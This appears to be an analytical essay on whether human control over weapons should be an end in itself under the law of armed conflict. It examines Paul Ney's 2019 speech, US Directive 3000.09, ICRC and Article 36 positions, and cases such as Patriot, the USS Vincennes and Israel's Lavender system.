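# Should Human Control over the Use of Force Be an End in Itself in the Law of Armed Conflict?

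## The rules on attacks and the meanings of human control

In May 2019 Paul Ney, General Counsel (chief lawyer) of the US Department of Defense, gave the keynote address to the Israel Defense Forces' Third International Conference on the Law of Armed Conflict. He said that human control over weapons can be a useful means of carrying out the rules of war, but "as such is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

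He was answering a proposal from some governments and many campaign groups that the law should require people to keep control of the weapons they use, even where a machine would do the job more accurately. States have discussed the matter in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. According to the news outlet Anews, they gave their experts two more years in November 2026 without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

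The law of armed conflict is the set of international rules on conduct in war, and it applies regardless of who was right to start fighting. Many lawyers call it international humanitarian law, or IHL, and the Pentagon calls it the law of war.

### Three rules on attacks

Most of the dispute concerns three rules that states wrote down in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only at military targets. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians and also indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. The rule of proportionality, also in Article 51, prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared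 with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions, in Article 57, applies to those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

These duties are quite different. Telling a tank from a tractor is mostly classification, and a machine could conceivably be scored on it. Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit, and lawyers disagree about when the harm becomes excessive. The law also judges attackers on what they could expect beforehand, so neither civilian deaths nor an accurate strike alone is enough to show whether an attack was lawful.

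A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary law binds states more widely and grows out of what they consistently do in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). The United States signed Protocol I but never ratified it, so the wording of Articles 48, 51 and 57 does not bind it as treaty text. It does accept the substance of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, all of which Ney named in the passage that contains his disputed sentence. An argument from the exact phrasing of Article 57 therefore has full force against Britain or France, which are parties, but less against the United States, which can question whether customary law includes that phrasing. Ney also reminded his audience that a state influences customary law by declaring what it thinks the law is, so a General Counsel's statement that human control is not an end in itself helps, in a small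 way, to make that the law.

### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention in those functions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, gives nearly the same definition. So does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's 2019 report, *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, distinguishes autonomous weapons as those that trigger their own attacks when something around them matches a general target profile. To varying degrees, the user does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

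Ney's own example was the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, a defensive weapon that shoots at incoming projectiles, which a human gunner could not do by hand. People set its rules of engagement, switch it on, watch it and can switch it off, but nobody approves each shot. At least 30 countries had supervised defences of this general type by 2015, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer by Horowitz and Scharre (2015) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Such systems had existed for decades without much legal controversy. The US directive exempts many of them from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass, if they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people.

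The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. Its operator chooses the type of radar and the area, but not the particular radar. Under the US directive, that difference determines whether a weapon counts as autonomous. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting one. A homing missile that an operator fires at the formation is therefore only "semi-autonomous", although its computer steers it. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons in this sense, since a person decides when they fire. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, because matching a radar signal to a list is enough.

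Journalists and officials often classify weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), "in the loop" corresponds roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, where a person selects the targets, "on the loop" to weapons that a person supervises and can stop, and "out of the loop" to the rest. These labels show whether a person is present but not what that person can do. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a bulb lights up. That person is in the loop but has no real control. A writer for War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, objects that loop language implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons such as artillery shells do not allow once fired.

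Official usage is also unclear. According to a Bloomberg story of June 2026, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revised US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. When asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions count as critical.

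It is more useful to define human control as the ability of people to determine or limit what a weapon attacks, where, when and with what effects. People can then exercise it in several ways:

- through the type of target, by restricting the weapon to radars or incoming missiles
- through area, by confining it to a stretch of open sea
- through duration, by having it shut down after ten minutes
- through supervision, by watching it with the power to intervene
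- through approval of each strike

More of one kind of human control can make up for less of another. An unsupervised munition that searches for warships for ten minutes in otherwise empty waters may leave its user less uncertain than a system that requires approval for every strike in a crowded city but gives the operator no reasons. The US directive relies partly on limits of time and area, requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within those its commander intended, or else to stop or get more input from the operator. The ICRC also accepts such limits, but holds that constraints set at the design stage are not enough on their own and that control at activation and during operation matters most.

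### "Meaningful human control" and "human judgement"

If control can take so many forms, a bare demand for "human control" rules out very little. Two British government statements unintentionally illustrate this. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a hypothetical drone that fired based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human, and had concluded that this "would be entirely legal" provided the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. The two positions are compatible if control means only that someone set the mission's parameters, which is true of every mission.

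The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of that policy by Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the Protocol I provision on reviewing new weapons. Article 36 asked that operators and planners have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects, that a person start the attack by a positive action, and that those responsible answer for the outcome. It wanted this control over *individual attacks*. One attack might include several target objects, but a weapon that carried out a series of attacks, each needing fresh consideration, would fall outside this control. Article 36 did not treat existing defences as an obvious breach. It noted that people cite control over where and for how long the sensors run as what makes the use of ship-mounted anti-missile guns lawful, and it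 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. In a 2014 paper, *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon and others meant control over its critical functions. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, found that even those who want the requirement had not settled its content. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of academics and engineers, proposed a far stricter version that required full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of aborting the attack quickly.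 Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since the catapult, and that nobody could ever abort a thrown rock. Their criticism of that definition seems right, but it doesn't apply to Article 36's milder word, "adequate", which Horowitz and Scharre preferred.

American policy uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human judgement is a person's own assessment, before or during an attack, of whether force is lawful and warranted, and a person can exercise it without having control. For example, a commander who studies an area carefully and then launches a missile that she cannot recall has exercised judgement but has no control after launch. Conversely, an operator with an abort switch has some control,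 but he can exercise very little judgement if he does not understand what is on his screen. The War on the Rocks writer prefers "judgment" because it places the human role in authorising force before anyone deploys the weapon, which is where he thinks it belongs.

How much judgement is "appropriate" remains unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible because no single level of judgement suits every case. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, takes the standard to mean that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override. The directive's glossary does not support so strong a reading, because it treats weapons with an operator override as only one kind of autonomous weapon.

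The directive's wording may also change soon, or may already have changed. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The same month, a Senate committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

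### What "an end in itself" could mean

Horowitz and Scharre sorted the advocates of meaningful human control into two schools. The first sees it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law, not as an additional requirement. The second, which they called maximalist, holds that existing rules are necessary but not enough, and that a weapon that could comply with all of them should still be illegal if it lacked sufficient human control. Horowitz and Scharre declined to choose between the two, but their own definition is closer to the first. It requires that operators make conscious decisions and know enough to ensure their action is lawful, and that weapons be tested and crews trained.

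The former school should be split in two, because it combines people who think human control helps with people who think the law cannot do without it. This leaves three positions. On the instrumental view, human control matters legally only so far as it helps to carry out other rules, and how much it helps varies from case to case. On the necessary-condition view, the law requires human control because people cannot meet the other rules without it. On the third view, human control is a free-standing duty, which a commander breaks if she lacks control, even if she breaks no other rule.

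Suppose a commander orders an attack on a column of army trucks, on a road that civilians also use. Article 57 obliges her to call it off if the harm to civilians would be excessive. If only a person watching the video feed could notice a school bus pulling in among the trucks, then somebody has to watch, and attacking without a watcher breaches the duty to take precautions. If a sensor could notice the bus and stop the attack as dependably as a person, the watcher would no longer be required. Human control is therefore compulsory in the first case only as a means of taking precautions, not as an end in itself.

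The ICRC would dispute the last step. It bases the necessary-condition view on whom the rules address, not only on what machines do badly: "It is humans, not machines, that comply with and implement these rules". On this reading, a better sensor cannot replace the commander's assessment, because the law requires her to make it. But the law requires it for the sake of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If those three rules were repealed, the ICRC's legal argument for control would lose its basis, whereas a free-standing rule requiring control would still apply.

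In this sentence, Ney clearly rejected the free-standing rule. He was less clear about the necessary-condition view, though a lawyer who thought control indispensable would be unlikely to call it "useful". He also made two claims, that control *is not* an end, which concerns current law, and that it *should not be* one, which concerns the law states ought to make. Elsewhere in the speech, he said that debates on the law of war tend to mix these questions.

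A rule can be binding in law even when what it requires has no moral value in itself. A driver who does 60 on an empty road with a limit of 50 has broken the law even if she endangered nobody, yet nobody thinks slow driving is good for its own sake. States could likewise adopt a free-standing rule of human control because a clear line is easier to police than the performance of every new weapon. Showing that human control has no intrinsic moral worth is therefore not enough to show that the law should leave it out. A person may also believe that a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim and still accept that no present rule forbids it. The ICRC allows for this when it writes that ethical limits may go beyond those in existing law.

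### The test question

Suppose an autonomous weapon were shown to comply with every existing rule at least as well as any human-operated alternative. The positions differ on whether using it would still be unlawful, and whether it should be. The hypothetical deliberately assumes this level of compliance to set aside the dispute over how well machines perform, which could otherwise hide a disagreement about principle.

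On the instrumental view, the answer to both parts is no. The British doctrine note of 2011 had already taken the same position on the law at the time, while conceding that distinction and proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine.

Those who hold the necessary-condition view because machines are not good enough must give the same answer once they grant the supposition, though they dispute whether anyone could ever show it to be true. The ICRC's version of the view does not accept the supposition. If only people can comply, a weapon has no compliance record of its own to compare, and what matters is whether its users kept enough control to make the judgements themselves. A tightly constrained weapon might be lawful, but the ICRC says that one that is unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space would be unlawful, because humans must make those judgements.

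Supporters of a free-standing rule answer that using the weapon should be unlawful, but they disagree about whether it already is. Article 36 thought there was a strong case that fully autonomous weapons conflict with the nature of the law. It conceded, however, that existing rules neither explicitly prohibit them nor explicitly require meaningful human control, so it wanted a treaty. Others hold that the principle of meaningful human control has always been implicit in the law, and that nobody needed to state it while using force always required a person. Horowitz and Scharre cite the philosopher Peter Asaro as holding this view.

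Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem a separate requirement of human control would solve if a weapon already satisfies distinction and proportionality. They found three possible answers in the literature. A malfunction might kill people with nobody to answer for it. Some decisions to kill may be moral judgements that a person ought to make, however well a machine could make them. And a weapon that is lawful when it works might, when it fails, keep selecting and hitting the wrong targets in large numbers.

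## The Pentagon's 2019 argument that control is only a means

Ney's sentence comes almost word for word from the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). The American delegation submitted that paper in August 2018, nine months before the speech, to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2017. The delegation wrote "control" where Ney said "human control". The speech also draws on two other American papers. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), from April of that year, collects examples of smart weapons that spare civilians. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), from two months before the speech, applies the rules on attacks to particular ways of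 using autonomy. The papers are more careful than the speech and contain some concessions that Ney left out.

### The argument in six premises

Ney did not number his premises, and he made the point about military and humanitarian interests separately, as the second of the speech's four themes. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The law of armed conflict is already coherent and comprehensive, so lawyers should meet a new weapon by explaining how existing principles apply to it, more than by creating new ones.
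2. Autonomy has in fact increased the control that people have over force. His example is the counter-rocket system.
3. Whether anyone has delegated a decision to a machine depends more on how they use the weapon than on whether it has an autonomous function.
4. Existing treaties do not seek to enhance human control "as such". They seek distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions.
5. Humanity and military necessity reinforce each other, so better military technology is likely to mean better compliance with the law.
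6. A new principle of human control would stigmatise technology that could help armed forces to comply.

Ney described human control as a means of implementing distinction, proportionality and precautions, not as a means to accuracy. He claimed accuracy, precision and speed as benefits of autonomy. An attack with a very accurate weapon can still violate all three rules. In April 2018 the United States cited the DAGR, a missile then under development that would deliver a ten-pound warhead within a metre of its intended target. If the commander has picked the wrong house, the missile will still destroy it, though with little damage to the neighbours. A person or a system still has to check the target and weigh the harm, and Ney allowed that human control may be useful for this.

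### "Is not" and "should not be"

The claim that human control *is not* an end in itself depends only on the legal premises that control for its own sake is not a purpose of the treaties and that existing law has no gap that a rule requiring such control would fill. Facts about weapons do not affect the claim, because the treaties would contain the same words even if autonomy abolished human control altogether. The claim needs checking against the treaty texts, since Ney named no treaty in support of it and the United States had offered only the CCW and its Protocols as examples. Ney himself, on another subject, quoted the Supreme Court's remark that the law of war presupposes that commanders control operations.

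Ney's claim that the law is comprehensive supports his argument less than it seems to. He meant that fundamental principles guide conduct wherever no specific rule applies. In 2018 the United States listed these principles as military necessity, humanity, distinction, proportionality and honour, and noted that the Martens Clause codifies the practice of falling back on them. That clause is the treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that specific rules do not cover. But if lawyers may answer new questions from principles as broad as humanity and honour, somebody may try to derive a duty of human control from them. Ney would presumably think the derivation wrong, but to show that, he would need an argument about what humanity requires, not just the claim that the law is comprehensive.

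The claim that control *should not be* an end in itself depends on the other premises: that autonomy increases control, that it need not involve delegation, that military and humanitarian interests converge, and that a new principle would do harm. It also depends on a premise Ney never stated, that only the aims of existing law could justify a rule forbidding weapons for lack of human control. If he is right on every fact and autonomous weapons protect civilians better, more civilians would die under such a rule. That is a serious objection, but it settles the matter only if the unstated premise is true. The United States came close to stating that premise in August 2018, when it wrote that using a technology that advances values such as the protection of civilians is "likely to be more ethical" than refraining. People who believe that a machine's decision to kill wrongs its victim reject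 the premise, and Ney did not answer them in his speech.

Some legal scholars had made similar arguments well before the speech. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher focused mainly on current law in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), arguing that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that most of the legal questions concern how forces use them. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman were more concerned with policy in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that a ban would not work and could keep states from using weapons that reduce harm, and they wanted states to develop standards gradually out of existing law. A later article, *Autonomous Weapons: How Existing Law Can Regulate Future Weapons*, nonetheless calls opposition to these weapons "hardly surprising", given the concerns about civilian casualties and gaps in accountability.

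The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* sets out how the department reads the law. According to its section on autonomy, the law does not specifically prohibit or restrict autonomy in weapons, and the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on the weapons. In its August 2018 paper, the United States added that a commander who uses autonomous functions "must make the legal judgments" that distinction and proportionality require. In March 2019, it repeated that the obligations fall on persons and not on weapons.

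The ICRC starts from the same point but disagrees with the Americans about when people must make these judgements. The Americans think a commander can make them before activating the weapon, relying on how it behaved in testing. The ICRC wants control during the operation as well. So "useful" understates what Ney's own government thinks the law requires of people. It holds that human *judgement* is compulsory and that human *control* over the weapon is one of several ways to exercise that judgement.

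### Manual operation and other kinds of control

Just before the disputed sentence, Ney said that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". He is probably right, and hardly anyone in the debate disagrees. Article 36's concern about anti-missile guns was the limits on their sensors. A person who sets such limits exercises control without operating anything by hand, and Ney's remark does not bear on whether such control has value. Within two sentences, he moved from manual operation to human control in general. He offered the silence of the treaties as an example of his point about manual operation, but it is an argument for the broader claim about human control.

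The American papers recognise that people can control a weapon without operating it manually. In August 2018, the United States explained that sensors and computers let personnel set the parameters for when, where and how a weapon applies force without steering it throughout, so it could argue that smart weapons have increased human control. The United States therefore uses "control" in a broad sense when it says autonomy increases control, but in a narrow sense when it denies that control has any value in itself.

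The two meanings of "control" also weaken the fear that a rule requiring human control would stigmatise autonomous weapons. If autonomy gives people more control, such a rule would favour these weapons. It would stigmatise them only if other governments took "control" to mean a person pulling the trigger. They might, since the United States was right that delegations in Geneva understood the term in different ways. That is a reason to define the term well, but it doesn't undermine the principle.

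Whether autonomy has in fact increased control depends on the weapon. The American examples fall into three groups that the papers tend to run together:

| Example | What a person chooses | What it shows about control |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bombs | The target, which the operator guides the bomb towards | Precision helps, with a person guiding |
| Hellfire and Javelin missiles | The target, which the missile then homes in on | The weapon more reliably hits what the person chose |
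| HARM anti-radar missiles, SMArt 155 shells, counter-rocket guns | A category of target | The user gets the intended effect more often, but does not choose each object |

The best-known case in the April 2018 paper is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. The United States recalled that hundreds of American sorties failed to destroy it over seven years, until a handful of laser-guided bombs succeeded. This is good evidence for precision but very little for autonomy. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy does not apply to laser-guided munitions, because an operator guides them manually.

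This dispute is mainly about weapons that look for a category of target, which involve a trade-off for the user. With an anti-rocket gun she gives up almost nothing, since she would want it to hit any rocket heading for the base. The United States made a similar point with an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds but gets what he wants, and the engineers could know in advance that he would want to avoid an accidental crash. But what a commander would want done about a vehicle approaching a checkpoint depends on facts that neither she nor the engineers have yet seen. It would take evidence to show whether machines handle such cases better than people do, and the anti-rocket gun doesn't provide it.

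### What counts as delegating a decision

Ney said a weapon that selects and engages targets *can* be used without handing any decision to the machine. That is true, but it does not show that people always use such weapons that way.

Two months earlier, a United States paper had distinguished three uses of autonomy. In the first, an operator selects a particular anti-aircraft battery and fires a missile that recognises it and steers itself to it. In the second, the machine only informs a human decision, as when radar traces incoming shells back to the gun that fired them. In the third, the weapon attacks specific targets that its user did not know about when she switched it on. The paper's examples of this third use are a system that protects a position against incoming fire and a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass.

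The first two cases involve little delegation. In the last, the commander chooses a type of target and a place, and the weapon determines which object it attacks and when. The United States argued that she can still obey the law if she intends to attack only military objectives, judges the risk to civilians beforehand, and takes precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. That seems right for the examples it gives, although mines are an awkward precedent because states restrict them by special treaty. But this argument defends the delegation as lawful, while Ney needed to claim that there was no delegation. The United States had been franker in August 2018, when it described the Pentagon's directive as a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions" (its quotation marks).

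Ney answered the proposed ban and the proposed principle of human control together, but his answer works much better against the ban. If he is right that delegation depends on how a weapon is used, that would be a good argument against banning a class of weapons for what they can do. It would not be an argument against a standard for how people use them, which is what many who ask for human control want.

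The March 2019 paper also goes further than the speech. In it, the United States suggested that a system that autonomously attacked enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire, and that using it might then be an additional precaution a commander should take. Under Ney's premises, the weapon in the test question is lawful. If it also spares more civilians, the law might weigh against a commander's decision not to use it. A free-standing rule of human control would forbid its use, and so could conflict with the duty to take precautions.

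Ney limited how far such reasoning can go. The Pentagon reads "feasible" precautions as those that due or reasonable care requires, and he insisted that taking a precaution once does not prove that the law required it. This protects a force from being held to a higher legal standard because it bought better weapons. It also weakens any argument that the law requires human supervision because some forces have provided it.

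### Do military and humanitarian interests converge?

Ney rejected the "oft-parroted view" that the law of armed conflict is a balance between military needs and humanity, though many lawyers describe it that way. He relied on the *Law of War Manual*, which defines military necessity as the principle that justifies the measures needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, unless the law prohibits them. It defines humanity as the principle that forbids suffering, injury or destruction *unnecessary* to a legitimate military purpose.

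Under those definitions, the two principles cannot conflict, because humanity forbids only harm that serves no military purpose. But this makes their convergence true by definition and doesn't show how many civilians will die. The definitions also fit badly with proportionality, which Ney accepts. If the only way to destroy an enemy radar were to bring down the occupied block of flats beneath it, the deaths would be necessary to the purpose, but the attack could still be unlawful because they were excessive. Proportionality therefore forbids some militarily useful attacks, which makes it the kind of compromise Ney denies.

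Ney also made a more plausible, factual claim. He said professional armed forces have their own reasons to avoid civilian deaths and needless destruction, so better technology is likely to improve compliance. The United States had given sensible grounds for this in April 2018: wasted force is expensive, accurate bombs allow forces to use fewer bombs and smaller warheads, and commanders in Iraq wanted infrastructure left standing for reconstruction. The argument assumes that a force will use greater accuracy to achieve the same result with less damage, and not to attack more targets. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to search surveillance video, could serve either purpose, because it could help analysts identify civilians, as Ney hoped, but also help them find more targets.

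The convergence claim is weakest on speed. Ney's evidence here came from Mosul, where the American command let lower-level commanders approve more strikes during the campaign against ISIS. Critics feared this would endanger civilians, but he said Pentagon studies had found the opposite, because those commanders understood the situation on the ground better and the facts had less time to change before the strike. The quicker decisions were better informed because authority had moved to people with better information, so the example supports autonomous weapons only if the machines would have better information too.

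The United States acknowledged in April 2018 that troops who must return enemy fire at once have less time for precautions. The following March, it listed urgency, the machine's rate of false positives, and how well other information supports the identification among the factors that decide whether an operator may reasonably rely on a machine's identification of a target. If there is no hurry and the context contradicts the identification, she should look further before striking. So the less time she has, the less checking the law may require of her. The United States argues that technology can give people more time. A robot can scout ahead so that no soldier has to shoot back immediately, and a gun that intercepts a rocket gives the commander a chance to consider her response.

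That is a good answer for defence. In attack, each side gains by deciding faster than the other. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone. It also says that American forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. Those reasons would apply even if the systems were somewhat worse at protecting civilians than the people they replaced.

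The best-known immediate critique of the speech, Just Security's *A Critique of Defense Dept General Counsel Ney's Remarks*, is about civilian casualties and urban warfare and does not discuss human control over weapons, but part of its argument applies here. Ney had quoted the Lieber Code, Abraham Lincoln's instructions to the Union army, as saying that vigorous war is better for humanity. His critic replied that winning quickly always suits the side that wins, so its lawyers and generals will want to believe that it also helps civilians, and if they are wrong, civilians suffer. A military that wants autonomous weapons faces the same temptation when it judges how safe they are.

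The critic also argued that the Pentagon's programmes implement the Pentagon's own reading of the law. If that reading counts too few people as civilians, even thorough compliance will not protect those it leaves out. A more accurate missile will not protect them either. Convergence is a fair generalisation about waste, but it is too unreliable to show by itself that the law should leave out human control.

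### Reviews in place of a new principle

Ney wanted each state to review its weapons rigorously under existing principles rather than adopt a new one, partly because of the danger of stigma. In August 2018, the United States had also argued that technology changes so fast that an international standard could be obsolete soon after its adoption, and that a weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might one day spare more civilians than the alternatives. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) records that in September 2020 the US delegation was still unpersuaded that states needed a treaty and again warned against codifying conclusions that technology would overtake.

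This argument counts against technical standards, such as a minimum number of seconds in which an operator can abort, but it is less persuasive against a general principle. The principle of distinction is much older than machine vision, and Ney's whole case is that it works for new weapons because it is general. A broadly worded duty of human control might last for the same reason, though it might also be as vague as the Americans feared.

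The preference for reviews assumes that officials carry them out carefully, and recent evidence on that is mixed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The division that helps teach the responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

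Legal reviews of weapons are also under time pressure. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an announcement that officials who approve anti-drone weapons must treat delay as an operational risk, and that legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. If reviews are the alternative to a new rule, it matters whether reviewers have enough time. A quick review can still be a good one, especially if it reuses earlier tests, and the order rules out breaches of the law or of safety.

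### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy rests on a clause requiring that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Commentators often paraphrase it loosely, as if it required a person to approve each strike. The clause was in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the version in force when Ney spoke, and the department kept it when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Separate paragraphs require the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and require the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise that judgement.

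Three senior officials must approve any non-exempt autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, each time verifying that the system allows for appropriate human judgement. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the design clause, which the weapon must still satisfy.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association complained of the omission, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissue a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, though it credited the clause with recognising the value of human judgement. The United States had called the term flexible in 2018 and later added that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. It gave the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defences as examples and expected more such cases as the technology improved.

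The clause looks like a free-standing rule, because a weapon whose design left people too little room for judgement would breach it even if the weapon never harmed a civilian. In practice it is closer to the instrumental view, because the level of judgement it requires can fall as machines improve. The clause is also a policy, which a later administration can rewrite. By Ney's reasoning about precautions, the United States can follow the clause for decades without accepting that customary law requires it.

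Another definition in the directive bears on convergence. The U.S. Department of Defense tells its engineers to minimise failures, but explains that this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, which never firing would achieve. The instruction is reasonable, and it means that the department's own policy balances military effectiveness against the risk of hitting the wrong people.

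The main wording change in 2023 seems to have been smaller than some readers thought. The definition of an autonomous weapon had used the term "human operator" and now uses "operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* treats the deletion of "human" as a change in the definition, but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person", so a machine cannot fill the role.

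A larger revision may follow. The White House's 90-day deadline for an update passed in early September, and the June memorandum also requires an annual review. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* predicts a potentially radical change in the American approach. The memorandum orders faster adoption, but it also calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), that respect the chain of command. The 2023 text remains the policy until the department issues a replacement.

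## Whether human control makes attacks more accurate

If human control is only a means to an end, the amount the law should require depends on how well people and machines perform. The evidence is incomplete. Armed forces publish little about their errors, the cases that become public are mostly disasters, and the experiments usually ask students or members of the public to review a computer's advice on a screen. Very little of the evidence concerns weapons that attack without anyone's approval.

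"Accuracy" covers three tasks. The weapon has to hit the point its user aimed at. Someone or something has to identify the target correctly, so that the aim point is a missile launcher and not a school. And someone has to judge how much harm the attack is likely to do to nearby civilians, and whether that harm is excessive. Guidance systems do the first task far better than people, so the dispute about human control is over identifying targets and judging civilian harm.

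Researchers can check whether a volunteer identified an aircraft correctly, but nobody has an established way to check whether a judgment that civilian deaths would be excessive is correct. The experiments therefore measure identification, or civilian tasks that resemble it, and test almost nothing about proportionality.

### Automatic defences and their accidents

The case for taking people out of the final decision is clearest in defence against rockets and shells. These arrive too fast for manual fire and are fairly easy to identify, because little else flies at a base on such a path. The Lieber Institute article on American policy makes a similar point about drones, saying that a defensive system under heavy threat may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

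That reasoning is weaker when friendly or civilian aircraft are in the same airspace. Patriot and Aegis, two of the American examples of defences suited to less human involvement, have both had notorious accidents, and these suggest opposite conclusions about whether human control makes attacks more accurate.

In 2003, Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two friendly-fire accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in the automatic tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made the initial error and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed.

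In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. This summary simplifies a confused few minutes, but on this account the passengers would have survived if the crew had deferred more to the system.

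The two accidents show that a human veto can fail in two ways, because the person may accept a wrong identification or overrule a correct one. A measure that reduces one kind of failure can increase the other. The accidents cannot show which arrangement is safer on average, since nobody has published a count of the times a Patriot crew stopped a mistaken shot or an Aegis crew rightly distrusted its display.

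### Brief reviews in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli machine-learning system, reportedly scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known militants. Officers approve the targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Their approval is the kind of human control most people picture.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that early in the war the army had let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the machine had chosen someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male (Longreads, 2024). The sources also said that officers knew the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

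The army disputes this account. It said, as quoted by The Conversation, that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compared the two accounts and found them partly compatible. In both, the machine does the initial screening, but they differ on how much vetting follows. The army's statement describes what analysts are required to do and doesn't establish whether they did it.

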